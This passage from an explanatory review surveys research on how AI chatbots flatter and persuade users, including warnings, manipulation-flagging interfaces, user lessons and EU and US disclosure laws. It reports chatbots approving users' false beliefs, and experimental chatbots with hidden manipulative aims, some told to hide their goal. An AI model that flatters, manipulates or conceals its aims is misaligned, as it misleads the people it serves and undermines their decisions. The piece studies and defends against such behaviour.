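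The drop in ratings is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. People who rate conversations also aren't typical users, and many who regret a decision never return to the chat to mention it. Claude's severity ratings are approximate too. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

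The continued approval of false beliefs is harder to dismiss. People who send a former partner a message that Claude wrote soon learn how the recipient reacted, and some wrote afterwards, "it wasn't me". But someone who comes to believe that colleagues are spying on them may never find evidence that settles the matter, and can explain away apparent contradictions. In the cases the researchers found, most of these users kept their beliefs, even after some had lost money or ended relationships.

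## Does a warning about persuasion protect people?

A single conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better prompts up to 27%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, found that chatbots could shift voters' preferences between candidates. Co-author David Rand told the podcast Research Matters that the effects were larger than one would expect from television advertising. Recognising persuasion may help people resist it. According to the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them treat the message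 as a tactic rather than neutral advice. Wood and Quinn (2003) reviewed experiments on forewarning and found that telling people beforehand that someone will try to influence them tends to increase their resistance.

### A short warning reduced attitude change

To test forewarning, Orchinik and Rand had chatbot users read a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and "may present information in a biased or selective way".

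In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. Participants gave their opinions before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges. One group in the second experiment also read which side the AI would argue for.

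| Experiment | Warning | Attitude change removed, in points out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 political questions | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 political questions | General, plus the AI's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Orchinik and Rand combined the two experiments and calculated that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which could be chance. Spearing and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their study, an explanation of AI's flaws lowered trust but did little to protect people from a misleading article.

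Telling people which side the AI was on added only 0.27 points to the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points in either direction. But a small difference would make sense, because people can usually tell which side a chatbot is on after a message or two.

### The reduction may be smaller than half

Orchinik and Rand also pooled the results in points instead of percentages. People who saw no warning moved by 8.42 points on average, and the warnings reduced this by 2.06 points. That is a 24% reduction, half the headline figure.

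Part of the discrepancy arises because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The 2.06 comes mostly from the housing experiment, which had more participants and measured the effect more precisely. The 8.42 probably draws about equally on both experiments. Its wide 95% interval, from 0.50 to 16.34, suggests that people moved much further in one than in the other. Movements of 4.4 points on housing and 12.4 on the other questions would fit these figures. The general warning would then have removed 41% of the movement on housing (1.81 ÷ 4.4) and 26% on the other questions (3.23 ÷ 12.4). This reconstruction is rough, but it shows why 24% isn't reliable either.

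Pooling percentages can also exaggerate an effect. The 48.1% combines 32 percentages, 30 of them from the experiment with 15 questions, where each comparison involved only about 27 people per group. Each percentage is the number of points the warning removed divided by the number of points people moved without a warning, and that second number varies a lot by chance in groups this small.

Suppose a warning really reduces movement from 10 points to 7 on each of two topics, a reduction of 30%. By chance, people without a warning move 14 points on one topic and 6 on the other:

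| | Moved without warning | Moved with warning | Points removed | Percentage removed | Weight in the pooled percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 14 | 7 | 7 | 50% | 91% |
| Topic B | 6 | 7 | −1 | −17% | 9% |

Averaging in points gives a reduction of 3 out of 10, which is the correct 30%, but pooling the percentages gives 44%. Standard methods give more weight to estimates that look precise, and dividing by 14 instead of 6 makes topic A's percentage look much more precise. The same chance result therefore makes the reduction look larger and gives it more weight. It is unclear how much this raised Orchinik and Rand's figure.

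Another problem works in the opposite direction. The AI argued against each person's starting opinion, or took a random side if they had answered between 40 and 60. Someone who answers 95 on impulse will probably give a lower answer the second time even without a conversation, and this drift looks like persuasion. It affects people with and without a warning equally, so the difference in points between the two groups is still a fair estimate. But the total movement overstates how much the AI persuaded anyone. If 2 of the 8.42 points were drift, the warnings would have removed 2.06 of the remaining 6.42, or 32%.

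Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide an independent check that avoids most of these problems. Their chatbot argued for one of 60 policies whatever the participant thought of it, and the comparison is a simple one between group averages:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label stating that the chatbot was AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

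Disclosing the aim halved the effect, but the disclosure was much blunter than Orchinik and Rand's paragraph. Participants spent at least ten seconds on a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, and a banner about its aim stayed above and below the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had also picked policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. This is good evidence that a detailed disclosure about a particular chatbot can halve its effect. For a general paragraph about language models, a reduction of between a quarter and a half seems plausible.

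### Warned people also argue more

People who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might be embarrassed to admit that it changed their minds. They can remember their first answer and repeat it, so a warning could reduce the change they report more than the actual change in their views.

Participants in the housing experiment also chose whether $100 should go to Right to the City, which works against gentrification, or Smart Growth America, which supports zoning reform. This choice is harder to fake than a stated opinion, because real money gave people who had changed their minds a reason to choose accordingly. But Orchinik and Rand averaged it with four opinion questions and don't report it separately, so their results don't show whether the warning affected where people sent the money.

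*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. A warning that makes people sceptical of information might therefore protect their opinions without affecting what they do.

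The conversations are better evidence that warnings change more than the final answer. People who saw a label stating the aim of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label (3.4 against 3.0), and said they had looked harder for flaws in its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, compared transcripts and found that people who had read a strong warning about ChatGPT's political bias also wrote more and argued more. Some of them may have acted sceptical for the researchers, but that takes more effort than repeating an earlier answer.

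### Knowing the author is not the same as knowing the aim

The plain AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment may have failed because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested a label that gave people new information. Their 1,601 American participants read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some people were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

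Without a label, 31% of people thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought a person had. The AI label convinced almost everyone that the author was an AI, but it made no detectable difference to how far their opinions shifted. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label might have removed up to about a fifth of the effect, but the data rule out anything close to the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved by disclosing the aim.

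This makes sense because people and AIs can both write one-sided messages. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument for paying athletes gives readers no new reason to doubt it, and they may even think that a machine has no stake in the matter. But if they learn that the AI was told to persuade them, they have a reason to ask what it left out.

Knowing the aim doesn't always protect people either. The "Sponsored" label on e-books removed only about a sixth of the chatbot's influence, and the banners about flattery had no detectable effect on how people judged their own conduct.

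### Software can point out tactics as they appear

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, designed a chat interface that shows users which messages to doubt, which a warning before the conversation can't do. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface displays a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labels the pressure it uses as emotional, cognitive or social. When the user clicks on the reply, the interface highlights the phrase concerned, names the tactic and explains how it may affect the reader and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label gives the share of replies that used a tactic.

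Smith and colleagues tested DISARM with 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. People's belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78% (d = 0.50).

People who used DISARM also thought much worse of the chatbot, rating its intentions at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their willingness to act on its advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics did. They mostly didn't confront it. Of their messages, 41% offered no resistance, 28% disputed the advice and only 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Awareness of manipulation apparently helped people discount the advice even when they kept chatting politely.

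The 78% is probably higher than any real product could achieve, because DISARM's interface read the chatbot's plan for which tactic to use before each reply, rather than detect the tactic itself. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers wouldn't supply that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model agreed with them barely more than chance. The experiment also tested the opening notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the notice alone might have produced much of the effect.

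*AI Watchdog* tested software that had to detect manipulation from the text of a conversation. A language model read each exchange, and an animated dog barked when the model detected a manipulative tactic. Besides the dismissible warning described earlier, the study tested a version that made people write a reply before continuing, and two that explained the tactics beforehand.

| Help given | Chose what the chatbot was steering them towards |
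|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Explanation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Explanation beforehand, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, dismissable | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss was significantly better than no help. In that group, 13% chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 50% of people who had no help. Each group had only 30 people, so the other versions may also have worked, and the study can't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective.

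No version of the warning significantly increased how often participants flagged manipulative messages, and 80% of participants flagged none. People with the dismissable warning may have made better choices without recognising the tactics. They may also have seen no point in flagging a message when the warning had already alerted them to it.

### False alarms would swamp real ones in ordinary use

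In the group with dismissable warnings, each person saw 18 ordinary replies and 10 that were supposed to contain a tactic. On average, the software missed 1.3 of the 10 and flagged 4.1 of the 18 ordinary replies, so about one warning in three was false. A few of the warnings about ordinary replies may have been justified, since the chatbot improvised its wording, but human reviewers found a tactic in only 2% of the ordinary replies they sampled.

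It may be tolerable for one warning in three to be false when more than a third of replies are manipulative. If only 10 replies in 1,000 were manipulative, software with the same error rates would catch about 9 of them and raise about 224 false alarms. This means 96% of the warnings would be false, and a user who checked every one would soon stop checking.

Manipulation could well be this rare even if a company attempted it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters. One group used a chatbot that argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, or about 80 over eight weeks. The chatbot mentioned basic income in an average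 of 3.0 of these conversations when it was arguing in favour and 1.8 when it was arguing against, and 40% of people never saw a mention.

Opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. So political persuasion appears to be much stronger when a whole conversation is devoted to it than when a chatbot can attempt it only if a relevant topic comes up. A warning before a conversation with a campaign's chatbot would cover the stronger case, and nobody would have to detect the chatbot's tactics. Shopping is different because every request for a recommendation is a chance for the chatbot to persuade.

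### A warning can also blunt accurate persuasion

Some persuasion corrects false beliefs. In earlier experiments by Costello and colleagues, personalised conversations with an AI greatly reduced belief in conspiracy theories (d = 0.79 and 1.15). If a warning made people resist these conversations too, it would leave some false beliefs in place.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested part of this question directly in *Just the Facts*. They had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, and varied one feature of the conversation at a time. They told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and compared them with 333 who had the standard conversation. The disclosure didn't substantially weaken the debunking. Neither did presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. The debunking was substantially weaker only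 when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

This is encouraging, but Costello and colleagues planned their group sizes to detect a warning that halved the effect, so they could easily have missed one that reduced it by a quarter.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found a loss of about that size when they warned people about bias instead of intent. Their 2,144 American participants each held a popular economic belief that most economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

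| Warning before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Bias against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with the photograph | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) |

Without a warning, 34% of people completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 22% with the stronger warning. General trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly (d = −0.10). DiGiuseppe and Robison calculated their percentages by dividing one average by another, so these figures don't have the pooling problem in Orchinik and Rand's 48%.

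The contrast with the conspiracy experiment suggests that the content of a warning matters. People who know that an AI wants to change their minds can still find its evidence convincing, but believing that it favours the other party gives them a reason to distrust the evidence itself. However, disclosing the chatbot's intent halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, even though that chatbot also relied on facts and evidence. This may be because the disclosure revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, which could have made it look dishonest, or because the subject was which policy to support rather than whether something had happened. No experiment has separated these explanations.

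Orchinik and Rand's warning mentions both an intent to persuade and biased information, so it could work like either kind. They tested it only on contested political questions and leave its effect on beneficial persuasion to future research. The trials of DISARM and *AI Watchdog* don't show whether those tools also put people off good advice. Everyone in the DISARM trial talked to a manipulative chatbot. The *AI Watchdog* trial included some choices that followed ordinary replies, but its compliance rate covers only the choices that the chatbot was steering.

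A better experiment would give people either an accurate or a misleading chatbot, with or without a warning, and measure whether their beliefs ended up closer to the truth. The answer would also depend on how often the chatbot misleads people. Suppose that 8 in 10 persuasive conversations move people towards the truth and 2 in 10 move them equally far from it. A warning would then improve beliefs overall only if the percentage cut in misleading persuasion was more than four times the percentage cut in accurate persuasion. If the chatbot were built only to mislead, any reduction in persuasion would improve beliefs.

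## What should users be taught, and does teaching work?

A company can only put a warning on its own chatbot, and a company that wants to mislead its users has no reason to add one. But users can carry habits and lessons from one chatbot to the next. The simplest habits concern what the user types, and a better prompt can get a better answer.

### Asking a question instead of stating an opinion

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a prompt affects sycophancy. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" The questions covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine.

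A language model rewrote each question as a plain statement ("Couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds"), a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"). Beliefs and convictions also came in the third person ("The user believes that…"). Every version had an opposite, for example that such couples do not have stronger bonds, for a total of 440 prompts.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded all the replies, including their own, from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero. The table converts the researchers' estimates into odds:

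| Change in wording | Odds of a higher sycophancy score multiplied by |
|---|---|
| From a question to a plain statement | 16 |
| From a plain statement to a belief | 2.4 |
| From a belief to a conviction | 1.1 |
| From the third person to the first person | 1.2 |

Leaving the opinion out therefore helps far more than softening it, and "I believe" is almost as bad as "I am convinced". The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, reports a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and all other prompts on the graders' scale. That would be 3.6 points out of 15, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1. The ranking of the wordings is probably more reliable than the size of the gap.

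The researchers then tried several ways to reduce sycophancy when the prompt wasn't a question. Telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%. Telling it to restate the prompt as a question before answering cut them by about 62%. Having a separate model rewrite the prompt as a question and pass on only that question worked best, cutting the odds by about 81%.

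An instruction not to flatter leaves the user's opinion in the prompt. The institute suggests that models agree more with users whose wording makes them seem more committed to their opinion. Rewriting the prompt as a question removes this cue, which may explain why the method worked best when the answering model was not given the original prompt.

Part of the improvement is almost automatic, since a model can't endorse an opinion the user hasn't stated. Questions got less flattering answers, but the scores don't show that those answers were more accurate, and the topics were chosen to have no single correct answer. No users took part, so the study can't show whether asking neutral questions helps people make better decisions. GPT-4o was also much more sycophantic than the two newer models, so users of current chatbots may gain less from asking neutral questions.

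As an invented example, suppose a user is about to type, "I'm convinced my sister was selfish to sell Dad's old piano without asking me. I should tell her so, right?" A first attempt at a neutral question might be, "Is it selfish to sell a parent's piano without asking your sibling?" This drops the conviction and the plea for agreement, but the word "selfish" still suggests an answer, and the sister's side is missing. A better version would be:

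"Two siblings inherited a piano. One kept it in a small flat for six years, then sold it without asking the other. What would each of them say about this, and what could they do now?"

This version gives the chatbot a fact in the sister's favour and makes it hard to tell which sibling is asking. It goes further than the yes-or-no questions in the study, so the extra benefit is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Users may also struggle to keep up the habit, because the neutral version will probably get a less pleasant reply, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies as higher in quality.

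### A short lesson made students reject good advice

Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that careful prompting can't eliminate hallucinations, so users also have to judge the answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested whether a short text could teach this. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their final year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a full lesson. The lesson also explained how ChatGPT predicts words, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. Students spent about four minutes on the lesson.

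Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejecting correct advice was statistically significant, and 36 students are too few to support the claim in the paper's title. Based on the published averages, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accepting wrong advice runs from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the lesson could have halved students' reliance on wrong advice or increased it.

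Rejecting wrong advice often didn't help, either. Of the 69 times students in the two groups rejected it, they found the right answer only 22 times. Doubting ChatGPT's answer is little help to students who can't solve the puzzle themselves.

Students who read the lesson felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits, which they may have already known. They also didn't take longer to decide whether to accept the advice. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so it is still unclear whether teaching works.

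Encouraging general suspicion also failed in a study by Peters and Scharlau, which gave people increasingly poor AI advice on classifying images. According to TRR 318, the researchers' centre in Paderborn, urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

### Practice helped pupils act on their doubts

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils first learned how language models work and fail. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

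Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using one | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

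The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues therefore suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem. Reading a four-minute text doesn't let people practise doing this.

The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because the school assigned whole classes by timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and their results might have changed the averages. The researchers didn't test whether pupils could recognise flattery or check facts outside the chat.

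Pupils' opinions of AI and of their own thinking skills did not predict what they did or how well they scored. A school that evaluates its AI lessons with a questionnaire may therefore learn very little about whether the lessons work.

### Playing the part of a language model reduced persuasion

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered, randomised trial with 274 US adults. One group took an interactive lesson, playing a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose the reply that a reward model would score higher. The lesson included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals. The other group watched a video about the history of AI.

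Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money without naming any cause, and one recommended hotels, some marked "Featured". The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% interval 4% to 65%). If a chatbot persuaded 50 in 100 people without the lesson, it would persuade about 37 in 100 with it. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a loss of trust doesn't explain the difference.

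The lesson appeared to make all three chatbots less persuasive, including the one collecting for charity. Fan and colleagues point out that, among people who agreed to pay, those who took the lesson gave more to the charity ($72, against $63 for those who didn't) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). This could mean they had become more discerning. But the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the amounts look hypothetical, since the study paid participants only $12 an hour.

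Participants used the persuasive chatbot soon after the lesson, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasts. The lesson's examples of manipulation may also have worked like the brief warning that Orchinik and Rand tested. Testing the lesson without those examples would show whether understanding how companies train models helps on its own.

### Children who built chatbots still made them sound confident

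*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 participants aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. They wrote rules for the chatbots, used sliders to set traits such as confidence and transparency, and tested each other's chatbots for false answers.

In surveys, participants aged 10 and over reported that they understood AI better and were more aware of hallucinations. There was no comparison group, and the surveys recorded only what participants thought they had learned.

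Many participants still built chatbots that sounded very confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.7 among the youngest children, 2.6 among those aged 10 to 13 and 2.3 among the teenagers. The age groups attended different workshops, so age may not explain the difference.

A high setting doesn't always mean that a child confused confidence with accuracy. One student made a chatbot that gave wrong answers on purpose and turned its confidence up as a joke, but chose a medium setting for a study helper so that it would accept corrections. Another called a deliberately wrong chatbot trustworthy because it did what it was meant to do. That is a reasonable use of the word, but when a teacher asks whether a chatbot is "trustworthy", students may be judging whether it works as intended rather than whether its answers are accurate.

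The workshop may also have taught students that a well-written rule stops a chatbot's errors, which isn't true outside the workshop. When a chatbot's settings were vague, the workshop software secretly rewrote its replies to include plausible errors, and it stopped once the settings were specific enough. One student added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and concluded that this had helped a lot, partly because the chatbot's displayed reasoning mentioned double-checking. But a model can write that it is double-checking without consulting any source.

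### People who know more about AI may only feel surer

Teaching could also do harm if it made users overestimate how well they handle AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13 right, about three more than people without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and estimated their scores less accurately.

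Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. This is possible, but the study didn't include any teaching, and participants rated their own AI literacy. People who overrate themselves on a questionnaire will probably overrate their test results too.

The participants may also have misjudged ChatGPT more than themselves, since they thought it would get 16.5 problems right on its own, the same score they gave themselves. If so, they needed to know how often ChatGPT fails at this kind of problem. In other experiments, people were helped by similar information, which described where a system fails.

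*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) objectively measured participants' knowledge of AI and tested the effect of explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. After the explanation, people who knew more about AI became more confident about their decisions. Those who knew less mainly lost trust in the chatbot and felt no surer about when to rely on it. Greater confidence doesn't prove that decisions improved, but the difference between the groups suggests that beginners need more than a list of risks.

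Paying people for good answers doesn't solve the problem either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI model that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and were willing to say they didn't know on 44%. With AI, these figures fell to 9% and 3%. When people using AI were offered money for good answers, the figures rose only to 16% and 8%.

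### Reflection tools show how people use a chatbot, not how well

Some companies are building prompts for reflection into their products. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced a dashboard that summarises when people use Claude and what for. It occasionally asks users to reflect, for example by naming a task they would rather do themselves even though Claude would be quicker. Users can also set quiet hours and break reminders, and can dismiss both.

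The dashboard shows comments on four skills, including "discernment", which means judging Claude's answers accurately. One comment might be that a user often rewrites email drafts in their own voice. But rewriting a draft doesn't show whether the user caught any errors, and the announcement includes no evidence that the tool changes what people do.

Few people may see the summary. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, Claude creates it only when a user opens the page in the settings, and it can contain mistakes. Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026) notes that the tool can suggest new ways to use Claude, which may suit Anthropic better than users who want to use Claude less.

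A more useful summary might tell users how often they asked for evidence before accepting medical or legal claims, or how often Claude agreed with an opinion they had stated. Biswas and Lin have shown that software can roughly count how often users question answers. A trial could give the summary to a random half of users and measure whether they catch more errors than the other half in the following month.

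### What to know and what to do

Wang and Kantarcioglu recommend checking a chatbot's answers against other sources when the stakes are high. Users need to read the sources themselves, because a citation can make wrong advice more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without a language model's help. Physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. But those who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% of the time without one.

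In the table below, "tested" means that a randomised experiment measured how the advice, or a close equivalent, affected people's opinions or decisions, whether or not the advice worked. "Partly tested" means that the evidence is indirect.

| Limit | What to know or do | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Expect more errors in rare details, such as obscure dates and references | Partly tested | Knowing where a system fails helped people use other kinds of AI |
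| False statements | Look up important details outside the chat and read the source | Partly tested | People searched more and got more answers right when an AI expressed doubt |
| Flattery | Ask a neutral question instead of stating an opinion | Partly tested | Dubois and colleagues found less flattery in the replies but didn't study users |
| Flattery | Remember that a chatbot may approve of almost anything | Tested | Banners lowered trust, with no detectable effect on how people judged their own conduct |
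| Flattery | Ask for the other person's side of a quarrel | Only plausible | Researchers have used both sides of a conflict to test models, not to help users |
| Persuasion | Before discussing politics, remember that a chatbot may select facts to persuade you | Tested | A brief warning removed perhaps a quarter to a half of the attitude change |
| Persuasion | Learn how training can make a chatbot persuasive | Tested | Fan and colleagues found less persuasion soon after the lesson, apparently even for a charity |
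| Persuasion | Ask who pays for a recommendation, and compare products elsewhere | Only plausible | The e-book experiments tested a label, not this habit |

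## What must companies tell users by law, and does it match the evidence?

Users can't make companies disclose facts about their chatbots, but laws can. Some laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to warn them about a chatbot's limits or to label advertising. Others ban manipulation or particular features, whatever the company discloses. Most notices now required by law state only that the chatbot is an AI, and in experiments this kind of notice has done the least to reduce a chatbot's influence.

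### Europe requires chatbots to identify themselves

The broadest rule is Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies to design conversational AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this duty falls on the provider, usually the company that offers the system under its own name, even if it is based outside the EU. The provider must inform people no later than their first interaction. It can choose the format, but has to consider children, older people and people with disabilities if they are likely to use the system.

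Companies don't have to tell users they are talking to an AI if that would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. A company could argue that it is obvious to anyone who deliberately opens ChatGPT. Someone who calls an insurer's phone line has far fewer clues that they are talking to an AI.

According to the guidelines, the notice should help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. The evidence gives little reason to expect this, since the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect when Ibrahim and colleagues tested it. But most people who join a chatbot experiment already know they are talking to a chatbot, and the law may not require a notice then. Gallegos and colleagues told people something new, that an AI had written a political message, and the message was still about as persuasive as it was without the label.

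The guidelines recommend more disclosure for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating. An agent should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. This is closer to the disclosure that halved persuasion in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, although telling users that an agent works for a hotel doesn't tell them its instructions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

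The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the act's rules on high-risk AI but not the duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies four extra months to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but only for systems on the market before 2 August. That extension ended on 2 December.

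### California and New York require reminders

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines these as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt.

California's companion chatbot law requires operators to tell most users that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The law firm Skadden's guide *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. An operator that knows a user is a minor must always tell them they're talking to an AI. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and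 that they should take a break.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. It would have required reminders for all users at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Operators would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, which might have covered the teasing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested. The final law dropped the rule on rewards and encouraging use, and narrowed the reminder requirement.

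Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell every user, adult or child, that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators must do so at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues.

The first periodic reminder, after three hours, would usually come too late even if it worked. The conversations in the experiments were much shorter, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's judgement after one short chat.

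### Laws rarely require warnings about errors

None of these laws requires the familiar notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. SB 243 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". That wording doesn't explain what could go wrong or which minors are at risk, so a parent would learn little from it.

Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy among companies' staff, not their customers. A bank may have to train the employees who run its chatbot, but the article doesn't require it to teach its customers anything. From February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus, they only have to "support the development" of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The main reason given in the new law is the burden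 on companies, especially small ones.

### Advertising labels and the ban on manipulation

Rules on advertising mostly predate chatbots. EU consumer law forbids companies from disguising paid promotion as editorial content, and US federal law forbids deceptive advertising in general. A company could break either law if its chatbot hides that a brand paid for a recommendation. A clear label may be enough to comply, even if it protects shoppers as little as the label in the e-book experiments did.

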